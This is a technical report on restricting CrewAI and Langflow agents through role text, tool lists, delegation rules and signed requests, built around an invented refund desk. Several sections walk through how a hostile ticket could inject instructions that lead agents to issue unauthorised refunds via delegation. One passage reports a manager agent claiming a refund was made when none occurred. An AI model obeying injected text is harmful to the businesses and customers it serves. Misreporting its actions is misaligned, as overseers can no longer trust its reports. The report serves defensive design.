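# Role permissions and task-flow rules as security controls in CrewAI, Langflow and similar multi-agent frameworks

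## How agents, tasks and flows work in CrewAI and Langflow

CrewAI and Langflow are open-source frameworks for building software out of language-model agents. A developer describes several agents, gives each one a job and some tools, and decides the order in which the jobs run. CrewAI is a Python library that developers set up through configuration files or code, while Langflow is a visual editor in which they draw much the same arrangement as a diagram. Agents built this way can read private records, send messages and spend money. To limit what the agents can do, developers first turn to the settings the frameworks already offer, which determine which agent does each job, with which tools, and when.

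Both products change quickly. CrewAI's current documentation is numbered 1.15.50. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026), a page that collects vendors' announcements, lists fifteen CrewAI releases between 23 October and 24 November 2026. Langflow is at version 1.13, released on 22 October 2026. Defaults can change between releases, so developers who rely on a default should check it in their installed version.

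### Agents, tool calls and task prompts

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting the model choose and call tools. The model only produces text. To look up an order, for example, it writes a request called a tool call, which names a function (such as `lookup_order`) and its arguments (such as an order number). The framework reads the request, runs the function, and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next turn of the loop. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer.

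The model only writes a request, and the framework then accesses the order database, usually with credentials that the developer supplied. Code can refuse the request before the framework carries it out.

The task prompt tells an agent what its current task is and includes any material inserted from users, documents or earlier tasks. The model also receives role text, which describes the agent's role, goal and background. CrewAI requires three such fields, `role`, `goal` and `backstory`, and says they "shape the agent's behavior". In a sample template from CrewAI, these fields go into the system prompt (the standing instructions that come first) and the task goes into the user prompt. The framework also adds its own formatting and behavior instructions, which CrewAI flags as a transparency issue because developers may not know they are there.

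In this report, a flow is the arrangement of tasks or components that determines what runs, in what order and with what inputs. CrewAI also uses "Flow", with a capital F, for a specific feature described below.

### The refund desk

An invented refund desk at an online shop will serve as the example from here on. It has three agents and five tools.

| Agent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Reads customers' tickets and summarizes what they ask for | `read_ticket` |
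| Checker | Looks up the order and asks a member of staff for approval | `lookup_order`, `request_approval` |
| Payer | Refunds the customer and writes to them | `issue_refund`, `send_email` |

The intended order is to read the ticket, look up the order, get approval if the amount is over 100 euros, pay, and notify the customer. Anyone who can write to the shop can write a ticket, and `issue_refund` moves real money, so the shop wants a ticket to lead to a refund only through the steps in between.

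### One run through CrewAI

In CrewAI the refund desk would be a crew, which is a set of agents plus a list of tasks. According to CrewAI's *Tasks* documentation, every task in the configuration file needs a description and an expected output, both in plain language. The file also names the agent that does the work. Descriptions can contain placeholders, such as one for a ticket number, which CrewAI fills in when the run starts.

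Suppose the developer chooses the sequential process, in which CrewAI runs the tasks in the order they are listed. The Reader's model first receives the role text and the task prompt, then calls `read_ticket` to get the ticket and writes a summary. CrewAI stores this summary as the task's output. The output is raw text by default, but a developer can ask for a fixed set of typed fields instead.

The Checker goes second, and its prompt contains the Reader's summary because a sequential crew passes each task's output to the next task as context. Developers can use the `context` setting to choose which earlier outputs a task receives, but CrewAI rejects a configuration in which a task draws on a later one. The Checker looks up the order, asks for approval if it judges that the amount requires it, and writes up what it found. The Payer then receives that write-up, issues the refund and sends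 the email.

The process guarantees that the Checker's task runs before the Payer's, but not that the Checker called `request_approval` during its task. By default, the Payer's only information about approval is text that another model wrote. If that text records an approval that nobody gave, the task order does not reveal the error.

CrewAI's starter project has the same structure on a smaller scale. A researcher agent with a web search tool gathers material on a topic, and a reporting analyst with no tools turns the findings into a report, which CrewAI saves as a file. Although the analyst never opens a web page, text that strangers published online can reach it through the researcher's notes.

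CrewAI's second process is hierarchical. A manager agent, which the developer defines or CrewAI creates, plans the work, assigns tasks to the other agents and reviews their results. CrewAI recommends this process for complex projects because the manager can match tasks to agents as the work unfolds. In the sequential version of the refund desk, the configuration file assigns payment to the Payer as the last task. Switching to the hierarchical process would give up that fixed assignment and order, because a model would decide which agent gets each task based on text.

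Developers who want tighter control than a crew offers can use CrewAI's Flows. A Flow is a Python class whose methods trigger one another, and a method can start a crew. Methods marked as routers choose the next step. In a market-analysis sample from CrewAI, the router compares a confidence score with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 and picks one of three branches. A refund desk's router could compare the refund amount with 100 euros, and no wording in a ticket could alter the comparison itself.

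The market-analysis sample never sets its confidence score, so the score stays at its starting value of zero and the flow always takes the low-confidence branch. A developer who adapts the code has to decide where the score comes from. If the refund desk took the amount from the Reader's summary, a model would in effect pick the branch, even though code does the branching. Taking the amount from the order database avoids this.

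### One run through Langflow

A Langflow user builds a flow as a graph on a canvas. Each box is a component, such as a text input, a language model, a database or an agent, and each line carries one component's output to another's input. For the refund desk, a user could place three agent components and connect the Reader to the Checker and the Checker to the Payer. Text would travel along those lines much as it travels between tasks in CrewAI.

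A line between two agents makes the second run after the first and receive its output, but a line from a tool to an agent's tools input only allows the agent to call the tool. The model still determines whether the Checker calls `request_approval`, and whether it does so before or after `lookup_order`.

In an example from Langflow (2026), patients book appointments at a clinic, and only members of the top "Gold" tier get a ten per cent discount. The booking tools come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to models through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol. The user could connect these tools directly to the agent, but in the example they first go through a Policies component, which wraps each tool in a check and passes the wrapped versions to the agent.

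A run starts when a patient's message reaches the agent. The model writes a tool call to book an appointment at a certain price. Before the tool runs, the check compares the request with the discount rule, and the booking goes ahead only if the request complies. The result returns to the agent, whose model writes a reply to the patient.

In Langflow, the protection depends on where the Policies component sits in the graph. The component also has a switch, and when it is off, the tools run as if the component were absent. Langflow can export a flow as a file and import it elsewhere, so someone can edit the limits drawn on the canvas just like the rest of the flow.

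### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text as a user, for example in a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or, at the refund desk, a ticket that the Reader fetches with `read_ticket`. Indirect injection is harder to handle in multi-agent systems because the person who started the run may be honest and never see the text.

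It works because a language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The role text, the task prompt, the ticket and the results of earlier tool calls are all in that sequence. Model developers label the parts and train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the contents of a document. But the labels are also part of the input, and the model's preference for one part over another is learned, so it is a matter of degree.

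Older software solves a similar problem more cleanly. A program that queries a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no such separate input for data. Adding one without defeating the model's purpose would be hard, because the Reader has to understand the customer's message, which is usually a request for someone to do something.

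In CrewAI, a developer can put a placeholder for the customer's message in a task description. CrewAI replaces the placeholder with the message, producing a single passage. Unless the developer adds a marker, nothing shows where the developer's text ends and the customer's begins.

Placeholders can also appear in the name of the file where a task saves its output, which led to a more conventional bug. CrewAI did not check the finished path, so inserted text could send the file outside its intended folder. Version 1.15.31, from October 2026, fixed this path traversal flaw, according to Releasebot. Software can check definitively whether a path stays inside a folder, but there is no equally definite test for whether a paragraph will influence a model's behavior.

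Code can sometimes use provenance instead, which is a record of where a piece of text came from. In CrewAI's spreadsheet feature, an agent will open a spreadsheet only if the link appears in the agent's own input, and never if a model or a tool produced the link. This rule tracks provenance only within one agent's run. CrewAI acknowledges that the input is whatever the developer's code passes in, so if that code passes in the output of an earlier step, links that a model wrote there count as input and the agent will open them.

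### Least privilege, and two kinds of limit

Least privilege is the principle that every user, program or agent should have only the permissions its work requires. The refund desk broadly follows this principle. If a hostile ticket takes over the Reader completely, the Reader can still only read tickets and write a misleading summary. This limit holds even if the attack goes undetected, but the misleading summary is still passed along towards an agent that can issue refunds.

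The value of dividing labor among agents depends on whether the constraints on them are advisory or enforced. An advisory constraint is stated in a prompt and holds only if the model follows it. An enforced constraint is applied by code outside the model and holds whatever the model writes. For example, a sentence in the Checker's role text saying that refunds over 100 euros need approval is advisory. The limit is enforced if the function behind `issue_refund` checks for a stored approval and rejects any refund over 100 euros without one. Langflow makes the same distinction in its description of the Policies component: "Prompts shape behavior, while policies constrain execution."

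A configuration file does not always show whether the software enforces a setting or passes it to the model as an instruction. CrewAI's `markdown` setting is a true-or-false switch, but according to CrewAI, turning it on adds formatting instructions to the task prompt and leaves the formatting to the model. A task's expected output is also a description for the model to read. For an output guardrail, which checks a task's result before the next task receives it, CrewAI accepts either a Python function or a sentence for a model to judge by.

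Other limits in CrewAI are fully enforced. When an agent has called the same tool with the same arguments and received the same result five times in one run, CrewAI stops the task, and it has no setting to change or disable this. The limit is meant to end pointless loops, so it would do little for the refund desk, where a single wrong call to `issue_refund` can do the harm.

Advisory constraints are still useful for matters such as tone and relevance, for which nobody can write an exact rule, and a capable model follows most of them most of the time. But a good record on ordinary tickets is weak evidence that the model will follow an instruction when a ticket's author is trying to defeat it. Enforced constraints are more reliable against such tickets, though only for the condition they test. A rule that blocks unapproved refunds over 100 euros will stop a 500-euro refund every time and will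 still allow a 90-euro refund to a customer who never placed an order.

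## Restricting an agent by its role and its tool list

The `role` field of a CrewAI agent changes only the text that the model receives, whereas in most business software a role such as "accountant" controls what a user can open and edit. What the agent can do depends on its tool list, the tools that the framework makes available to it. A developer can give an agent a cautious role and a tool that moves money, and CrewAI will still run it.

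### Role text and tool lists

According to CrewAI's *Agents* documentation, `role` defines an agent's function and expertise, `goal` guides its decisions, and `backstory` gives it context and personality. A developer might write that the Reader summarizes tickets and never handles money. CrewAI passes that sentence to the model but has no code to enforce it. In a hierarchical crew, role text also influences which tasks the manager gives an agent.

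Role text can also change from run to run, because CrewAI accepts placeholders in all three fields. The role of its sample researcher, for example, begins with whatever topic the user enters. If the refund desk filled such a placeholder with the subject line of a ticket, the customer's words would enter the system prompt, where the model could follow them as if they were the developer's instructions. Developers should therefore keep outside text out of these fields.

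The `tools` field is empty by default, so an agent gets only the tools that someone adds. CrewAI also puts their names in the prompt and, by default, tells the model to pick one. That instruction is advisory, so a hostile ticket might still lead the Reader's model to write a call to `issue_refund`. The call fails because the framework has no function by that name to run for the Reader, which makes the tool list an enforced constraint.

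The `tools` field doesn't list everything a CrewAI agent can use. Agents can also act through remote MCP servers and through apps, CrewAI's name for integrations with other platforms, and permission to delegate comes with tools of its own. A review of what an agent can do has to include all of these.

### How well role text holds

There are few measurements of how well role text alone restricts an agent. A direct test would give the Reader all five refund desk tools, tell it in its role text to use only `read_ticket`, and count how often it called the other four on both ordinary and hostile tickets.

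The closest published experiment measured harmful answers rather than forbidden tool calls. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) tested defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. They used two eight-billion-parameter models, one with safety training and one without. In their role-based defense, one agent rewrote each request to remove unsafe intent, the main model answered it, and a third agent approved or discarded the answer. The attack success rate fell from about 33 per cent to zero for the safety-trained model, and also fell to zero for the other model.

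That result provides little evidence about role text, since the rewriting and the final check could account for all of it. A pipeline that blocked every request would also have scored zero, because the success rate does not count harmless requests that the defense blocks.

Wong and colleagues also tested a defense that relied more on the prompt. It cleaned and lightly reworded each request, then chose a milder or stricter system prompt depending on how closely the request resembled known unsafe ones. Attack success fell from about 36 to 28 per cent for the safety-trained model and from 60 to 55 per cent for the other, so most of the attacks that had worked before still worked. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

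*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) takes a firmer view, calling attempts to make a model safe through its system prompt "brittle and fundamentally unreliable". It recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that an attacker may already control the model. The paper bases this argument on known attacks and gives no failure rate for role text. The argument is still enough for the refund desk, because if the Reader has no tool that pays, the shop does not need to know how often the Reader would obey its role text.

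### Role-based access control

Role-based access control (RBAC) gives "role" a stricter meaning. It starts from a set of users *U*, a set of roles *R* and a set of permissions *P*, where a permission is an operation on some object, such as reading a customer record. Two relations connect these sets:

- User assignment, *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*, contains the pair (*u*, *r*) if user *u* holds role *r*.
- Permission assignment, *PA* ⊆ *R* × *P*, contains the pair (*r*, *p*) if role *r* includes permission *p*.

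A user may perform an action exactly when some role connects the two:

allowed(*u*, *p*) ⇔ there is a role *r* with (*u*, *r*) ∈ *UA* and (*r*, *p*) ∈ *PA*

The system refuses everything else.

In the refund desk example, the agents are users and each tool is a permission. The Reader holds the role "ticket reader", which *PA* pairs only with `read_ticket`. A request from the Reader to run `issue_refund` fails because no role connects the two. Renaming the role to "head of payments" would not change its permissions, but adding the pair ("ticket reader", `issue_refund`) to *PA* would let the Reader issue refunds. In CrewAI, by contrast, the wording of the role text can change what the model does, and the text has no such pairs to add or remove.

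CrewAI's tool lists connect agents directly to tools, with no roles in between. With three agents doing three different jobs, the outcome is the same as under RBAC, but separate tool lists become harder to maintain as the desk grows. Suppose the shop runs twenty Readers, one for each language, and decides that none of them should open attachments any more. Under RBAC it removes one pair from *PA*, whereas with separate tool lists it has to edit twenty agents and may miss one. Del Rosario and colleagues add that logs can record the role under which each action was taken, which makes auditing easier.

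Many RBAC systems also have sessions, in which a user works with only some of their roles active. For instance, an administrator can read email in a session without administrator rights. A session can reduce a user's permissions, but it cannot add any that the user's roles don't include. CrewAI lets developers set a tool list for a single task, and unlike a session, this list can add permissions as well as remove them.

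### When a task has its own tool list

In CrewAI, both agents and tasks have a `tools` field. The agent's list applies unless the developer sets one for the task, which replaces the agent's list for that task.

In CrewAI, a task's tool list replaces the agent's own list, so a task can give an agent a tool it otherwise lacks. In one example in CrewAI's documentation, the research agent has no tools, but the task supplies a web search tool that the agent can use during that task. If the two lists were intersected, the agent could use only the tools that appear in both. The documentation can be misread on this point because it describes a task's tools as those "the agent is limited to use for this task", which suggests a selection from the agent's own tools.

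Users who have looked at the code report the same. In *Tool Best Practice*, an undated thread on CrewAI's community forum, one of them explains that a task's own tool list replaces the agent's list, even when the agent's list is blank. He still recommends choosing the task's tools from the agent's list, which he compares to keeping a jackhammer out of a contractor's reach while he changes a faucet, but CrewAI leaves it to the developer to do this.

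The rule is the expression `task.tools or agent_to_use.tools or []`, according to *Fix tool propagation bug in hierarchical crews* (2025), a change to CrewAI's code that the AI coding agent devin-ai-integration proposed. Python treats an empty list as false, so if a developer gives a task an empty list to mean "no tools for this task", the task falls back on the agent's tools.

The table applies both rules to a task that belongs to the Payer, whose own tools are `issue_refund` and `send_email`.

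| Task's tool list | Tools available under replacement (CrewAI) | Tools available under intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | `issue_refund`, `send_email` | `issue_refund`, `send_email` |
| `send_email` | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| `send_email`, `lookup_order` | `send_email`, `lookup_order` | `send_email` |
| Empty | `issue_refund`, `send_email` | None |

For security, the third row matters most. Under intersection, a reviewer can learn from the Reader's own list the worst that any task can let the Reader do. Under replacement, the reviewer must also read every task, and check again whenever someone edits one. A colleague who adds `issue_refund` to the ticket-reading task gives the refund tool to the agent that reads strangers' messages, even though the Reader's own configuration file hasn't changed.

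Developers can add the missing protection with a few lines of code that compare each task's tool list with its agent's before the crew starts, and stop the run if the task lists a tool the agent lacks. Stopping the run is safer than giving the task only the tools that appear on both lists. If the lists had no tools in common, the task's list would be empty, and CrewAI would fall back on the agent's full list.

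An agent may also receive different tools at run time from those in its configuration. CrewAI copied an agent's tools into its tasks when it created the tasks, so in hierarchical crews the manager agent picked up the tools of the agents it managed. A manager at the refund desk could have received `issue_refund` even though no developer had put it on the manager's list. To fix this, devin-ai-integration proposed working out the tools only when a task runs.

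Developers therefore have reason to check what the model receives. CrewAI publishes sample code that prints an agent's prompt, but the code checks only the agent's own list to decide whether the agent has tools, so it would miss a tool that came from a task. Monitoring software that records each request to the model is more reliable, and CrewAI recommends it for production use.

In Langflow, an agent has the tools that users connect to it on the canvas. Langflow's 2024 documentation also describes a component for CrewAI agents with fields for role, goal and backstory. Deleting the line between a tool and an agent takes the tool away from the agent, whatever those fields contain. To give one agent different tools at different steps, a user can place two agent components with the same instructions and connect different tools to each.

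### A lasting ceiling with a list for each task

Del Rosario and colleagues proposed in September 2025 to combine the two kinds of limit. A role would set a lasting ceiling on what an agent may ever do, and a tool list would narrow this further for each task. In the notation above, an agent *a* working on a task *t* could use

available(*a*, *t*) = ceiling(*a*) ∩ tools(*t*)

where ceiling(*a*) contains every permission that *a* holds through its roles. This is the intersection rule, with RBAC supplying one side of it.

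In one example, an agent that extracts customer feedback has the role `DataReader` and, for this task, one tool for reading files and one for summarizing text. Code checks the role against a fixed table of permissions. If the plan also included a tool for writing files or sending messages, the system would reject the call when the agent tried to make it, because `DataReader` does not permit such tools.

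The two limits prevent different mistakes. With only a ceiling, an agent could use any of its tools at any point in the run. For example, a financial agent in the paper can look up market data and execute trades, but its research task should offer only the lookup. Without the ceiling, one careless entry in a task list can give any agent any tool, as in the third row of the table above.

Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent's tool list in CrewAI as all the tools the agent could use, and a task's tool list as a subset of it. That would set the limit they want on the agent's tools, but CrewAI does not restrict a task's list to tools on the agent's list.

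The proposal's weak point is how agents get their roles. The paper is about plan-then-execute systems, in which a model called the planner writes a plan that other components carry out, and it suggests that the planner assign the roles. In RBAC terms, a model would then be writing the user assignment *UA*. If hostile text reached the planner, the planner could give an agent a more powerful role, and the code would enforce the wrong limit on that agent's permissions. The refund desk can avoid this by fixing each agent's role in its configuration and letting the planner choose only the task's tools.

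The same caution applies to the paper's design for LangGraph, another agent framework. The planner names one tool for each step, and the program creates a temporary agent that has only that tool. The agent can't use other tools during the step, but the planner still decides which tool it gets.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* also starts from role-based ceilings, then adds a classifier that estimates from context which tools a task needs, and a set of prohibited tool combinations. The prohibited combinations address a gap in ordinary tool lists, which allow or deny each tool separately. A tool that reads private records and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable, but an agent with both can email the records to a stranger. The role-based ceiling limits the harm if the classifier misjudges a task.

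Del Rosario and colleagues wrote that CrewAI had not yet implemented RBAC for agents, and this still appears to be true. CrewAI's August 2026 documentation lists 28 agent attributes, none of which links an agent to a named set of permissions. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no such feature in the releases from 24 June to 9 September 2026, though CrewAI releases new versions often and a later one could add it.

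The role-based permissions in CrewAI's hosted platform apply to people rather than agents, and control, for example, who may deploy a crew. The platform also has organization-wide rules that administrators can target at particular tools, but the ones CrewAI describes remove personal data from records of runs and do not control which agent may call which tool.

Outside products are available to fill this gap. Cerbos, which sells authorization software, describes an integration in which developers list the tools each agent role may call. Before every tool call, the application sends the agent's identity, the tool's name and the resource concerned to a separate program, which returns "allow" or "deny". The application has to enforce that decision. It also has to take the agent's identity from its own configuration, because an identity written into the request by a model could be manipulated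 like any other text.

### Counting permissions at the refund desk

The refund desk has three agents and five tools, so there are 15 possible agent-tool pairs. If every agent had every tool, an attacker who used a hostile ticket to take over the Reader could issue a refund directly. The tool lists in the original design give the Reader one tool, and the Checker and the Payer two each. They allow only 5 of the 15 pairs, and none of those lets the Reader or the Checker issue a refund.

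Task lists can narrow this further. The developer splits the Checker's task and the Payer's task in two each, making five tasks in all, and gives each task a single tool.

| Task | Agent | Tools without a task list | Tool with a task list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Reader | `read_ticket` | `read_ticket` |
| Look up the order | Checker | `lookup_order`, `request_approval` | `lookup_order` |
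| Ask for approval | Checker | `lookup_order`, `request_approval` | `request_approval` |
| Issue the refund | Payer | `issue_refund`, `send_email` | `issue_refund` |
| Notify the customer | Payer | `issue_refund`, `send_email` | `send_email` |

The whole run still has 5 live pairs, but only one at any moment. For example, while the Payer writes to the customer, text from the ticket can no longer cause it to issue a second refund, because `issue_refund` is not available during that task. The split requires some extra model calls and adds two points where one task passes text to another.

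It also creates more places for a configuration error. If someone forgets the tool list on the notification task, the Payer has `issue_refund` again. The same happens if the shop later adds a task where the Payer only writes a daily report and gives that task an empty tool list. A separate agent with no tools would be safer for the report.

A tool list makes a tool available without making the agent use it, so the Checker can still skip `request_approval`.

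### What a permitted tool can still do

Counting pairs treats all tools as equal, but some can do far more than others. A tool that runs code the model has written may be able to do everything the other tools do, if the code can reach the same databases and passwords. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore insist on running such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. They recommend creating a new container for each piece of code and destroying it afterwards. CrewAI has removed its code interpreter from its tool collection and now directs developers to outside sandbox services.

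`issue_refund` is much narrower, but it can still cause a loss. Suppose it takes an order number, an amount and a bank account. A customer is owed 40 euros, and the Payer, misled by the Reader's summary, sends 4,000 euros to somebody else's account. The call passes every limit in this section because `issue_refund` is included in the Payer's role, its own tool list and the list for the current task. In RBAC a permission can name the object as well as the operation, but an entry in a tool list lets the model call the tool with any arguments.

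The tool list also does not limit how often the Payer uses the tool. By default, CrewAI allows an agent 20 iterations before it must give its best answer, so the Payer could issue several refunds within one task.

The shop can reduce the risk by redesigning `issue_refund` to accept only an order number. The tool could then look up the amount and the account in the order database and block a second refund for the same order. The Payer could no longer invent an amount or a recipient, though it could still refund the wrong order. If the shop needs the Payer to set the amount, perhaps for partial refunds, it has to check the arguments of each call before the tool runs.

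## What happens to permissions when agents delegate

An agent delegates when it hands a task or a question to another agent, which may have different tools. The Reader at the refund desk has no payment tool, so a call from its model to `issue_refund` fails. But if the Reader can ask the Payer for help, it can cause a refund without calling `issue_refund` itself.

### How a CrewAI agent passes on work

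A CrewAI agent can delegate only if its `allow_delegation` setting is on. CrewAI's agent documentation lists the default as false, and its *Hierarchical Process* guide says that delegation is "now disabled by default". But an FAQ for CrewAI's hosted platform still lists the default as true. Developers can avoid relying on the default by setting the value explicitly for every agent.

Turning the setting on gives the agent two extra tools. According to CrewAI's *Collaboration* guide, one delegates work to a coworker and the other asks a coworker a question. Both take three arguments: the task or question, some context, and the coworker's name. If the developer turns delegation on for the Reader, a request to the Payer goes like this:

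1. The Reader's model writes a call to the delegation tool, in which it names the Payer and describes the task.
2. CrewAI compares the name with the tool's list of coworkers and rejects the call if the name is not there.
3. CrewAI turns the description and the context into a new task for the Payer.
4. The Payer's model works on that task in its own loop, with its own role text and tools.
5. The Payer's answer goes back to the Reader as the result of the tool call, and the Reader continues.

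The delegation tool enforces the list in step 2. In *Hierarchical Process - Manager Cannot Delegate Issue*, a thread on CrewAI's community forum, a user describes a manager agent whose list contained only the manager itself. He had named the two workers in the manager's `backstory`, and the model tried to delegate to one of them, but the tool rejected the call. Another user replied that naming the workers in the `backstory` could not work, because the tool would reject even a correctly spelled name.

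The other steps have no comparable check on authority. The delegation tools have no argument for a tool list, so the Payer can use every tool on its own list. In the planned run, task lists limited the Payer to one tool at a time, but they do not cover a new task that the Reader's model creates during the run. The refund would also go out during the Reader's task, before the Checker has started.

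`allow_delegation` controls only whether an agent may send work to others. In one of CrewAI's examples, a manager delegates to a researcher and a writer who both have the setting off. Turning it off for the Payer would not stop other agents from sending the Payer requests, so the developer has to turn it off for every agent that should not reach the Payer. For finer control, CrewAI suggests writing collaboration rules into an agent's `backstory`, such as which coworker should get research tasks, but those rules are advisory.

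Delegation also increases the number of agent-tool pairs. The tool lists allow 5 of the 15 possible pairs at the refund desk. If only the Reader can delegate, it can reach all five tools, one directly and four through its coworkers, and the total rises to 9. If all three agents can delegate, the total is 15, the same as if the developer had given every tool to every agent. Indirect access is weaker than direct access because another model has to agree to the request, but that limit is advisory.

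### What the receiving agent learns

A test recording from CrewAI's code repository, which Glama hosts, contains the exact text that two agents received in September 2024. A manager agent had to give an article title a score from one to five, and its only coworker was an agent with the role "Scorer". The manager's model received a tool description with an instruction to explain everything, because coworkers "know nothing about the task".

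The Scorer's prompt contained its role text, the question, the context that the manager's model wrote, and an instruction to answer "your coworker asking you this". It did not identify the coworker, list the coworker's permissions or include the original task.

The original task was only to give a score, but the manager's model also added context telling the Scorer to judge the title's quality, relevance and appeal. Nothing in the Scorer's prompt distinguished the user's request from the manager's additions. This did no harm when scoring an article title, but at the refund desk it would leave the Payer unable to tell a customer's wish from a staff decision once the Reader's model had rephrased both.

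CrewAI may have changed the wording of these prompts since 2024, but its current delegation tools still have no field for the requester. The Reader's model could write a name and a reason into the context, but the name could be wrong, and the Payer would have nothing to check it against.

### The manager in a hierarchical crew

In the hierarchical process, delegation is the norm because the manager agent allocates tasks according to what CrewAI calls the other agents' "roles and capabilities".

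In the 2024 recording, the manager's prompt identified its coworker only by role name and did not list the coworker's tools. Role text therefore helps a model choose which agent's tools to use. A manager at the refund desk could send tasks to all three agents, so text that misled the manager could reach every tool in the crew.

The manager may also run tasks that a request doesn't need. *Why CrewAI's Manager-Worker Architecture Fails* describes a GPT-4o test of a support desk with a triage agent, a technical specialist and a billing specialist. Asked about an overheating laptop, the triage agent correctly labeled the ticket "Technical" and the technical specialist gave a good answer. The manager, which CrewAI had created, then ran the billing task as well, and the billing specialist's confused reply replaced the good answer. A refund desk built this way might run its payment task for a customer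 who only had a question.

A custom manager with detailed instructions did better. It skipped the specialist a ticket did not need and combined both answers when a ticket needed both. But those instructions were all in the manager's prompt, and none of the four test tickets was malicious.

The same test also shows a risk of relying on the manager to review results. In one ticket, a customer complained of a double charge, and the manager passed on a final reply saying that the desk had confirmed the duplicate and started a refund. None of the specialists had any tools, so no refund could have taken place.

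### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the Payer's position the confused deputy problem, in which a component with authority acts for a requester that lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that name, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in SYSX.

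The user had no right to write to that file, and the compiler worked as programmed. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the license from Tymshare and the permissions of whoever ran it. The license was meant for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which one applied when it opened a file.

Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Some users had good reason to send output to SYSX, and banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files there exposed. The engineers added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. An equivalent for the Payer, in which its model stated whom it was acting for, would have a further weakness, because the text that misled the model could also affect that statement.

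At the refund desk, a hostile ticket misleads the Reader's model into asking the Payer for a refund. CrewAI confirms that the Reader has the delegation tool and that the Payer is on its list of coworkers. The Payer's model accepts the task and calls `issue_refund`, which is on the Payer's tool list. Every check passes and the shop pays the refund, but no step checks whether the Reader, or the customer who sent the ticket, had the authority to cause it.

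### Three rules for delegated authority

Let perm(*x*) be the set of permissions that agent *x* holds. When a requester *q* asks a receiver *r* to do something, a system could let *r* use its own permissions, *q*'s permissions, or only the permissions that both hold. For the refund desk, perm(Reader) = {`read_ticket`} and perm(Payer) = {`issue_refund`, `send_email`}.

| Whose permissions apply | Set | Reader asks Payer | Payer asks Reader |
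|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver's | perm(*r*) | `issue_refund`, `send_email` | `read_ticket` |
| The requester's | perm(*q*) | `read_ticket` | `issue_refund`, `send_email` |
| Both (intersection) | perm(*q*) ∩ perm(*r*) | None | None |

When one CrewAI agent delegates a task to another, the task runs with the receiver's permissions. This lets an agent get a specialist's help with a job it could not do itself, but it also creates the confused deputy problem, in which an agent with fewer permissions can get one with more to misuse them.

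Using the requester's permissions stops the Reader from causing a refund. But if the Payer asked the Reader to look up a detail in the ticket, the Reader would lose `read_ticket`, the one tool it needs, and gain `issue_refund` while handling a stranger's message.

The intersection is the safest of the three, because a request can never give either agent a permission it did not already have. The same rule works for longer chains. If the Reader asks the Checker and the Checker asks the Payer, the system intersects all three agents' permissions, so adding an agent never adds permissions to the result.

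At the refund desk, strict intersection always leaves an empty set of tools, because the shop followed least privilege and gave no two of the three agents a tool in common. The Payer cannot ask the Reader to reread a ticket, and the Checker cannot ask the Payer to make a refund that a member of staff has just approved. The more carefully a developer separates the agents' tools, the less work the agents can delegate to one another under this rule.

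### Passing a specific grant along

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. In his version of the compiler, the user passes a capability for the output file instead of a name. The compiler uses that capability to write the debugging output and a separate one of its own to write the statistics. A user who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write debugging output to it.

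The refund desk could do something similar with a grant *G*, a set of narrow permissions that travels with a request:

effective(*q*, *r*, *G*) = perm(*r*) ∩ (perm(*q*) ∪ *G*)

Suppose a member of staff approves a refund of 140 euros on order 1043. The approval system, which is ordinary code, creates a grant for that one refund and attaches it to the Checker's request. Treating `issue_refund` as the set of all refunds the tool could make, the Payer's effective permissions are

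{`issue_refund`, `send_email`} ∩ {`lookup_order`, `request_approval`, refund of 140 euros on order 1043} = {refund of 140 euros on order 1043}

The Payer can make only that refund. If the Reader sends the same request without a grant, the resulting set of permissions is still empty, no matter how convincingly the Reader claims that the refund was approved.

This works only if no model can create a valid grant simply by writing one. The code behind `issue_refund` should look up the grant in the approval system's records, take the order and amount from that record, and mark the grant as used. The shop also has to work out which permissions each job needs. In the calculation above, the Payer loses `send_email`, so it could not notify the customer until the approval system issued a grant for that message too.

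For a small desk, it is simpler to leave delegation off and have the developer assign each task to an agent in advance. This removes the Reader's direct route to the Payer, but the confused deputy problem remains because the Payer still acts on text that began as a customer's ticket and reached it through earlier tasks.

### Signed requests in Authenticated Workflows

Any rule that depends on who is making a request needs a trustworthy record of the requester's identity. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) proposes a way to provide that record. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, and the design runs on that company's software.

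Every agent and every tool gets its own pair of cryptographic keys, a private one for signing and a public one with which others can check the signature. A request then has three parts:

Invocation = (Args, Policy, MAC), where MAC = Sign(*K*, Args ‖ Policy)

Here Args stands for the arguments, Policy identifies the rules that apply, *K* is the sender's key, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. A tool runs only if code at the receiving end verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has swapped the policy, and finds that the request complies with the policy.

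A policy *P* = (*R*, *D*, *C*) lists allowed resources, denied resources and further constraints, such as a maximum amount. When two policies apply, the system combines them:

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂, the stricter of *C*₁ and *C*₂)

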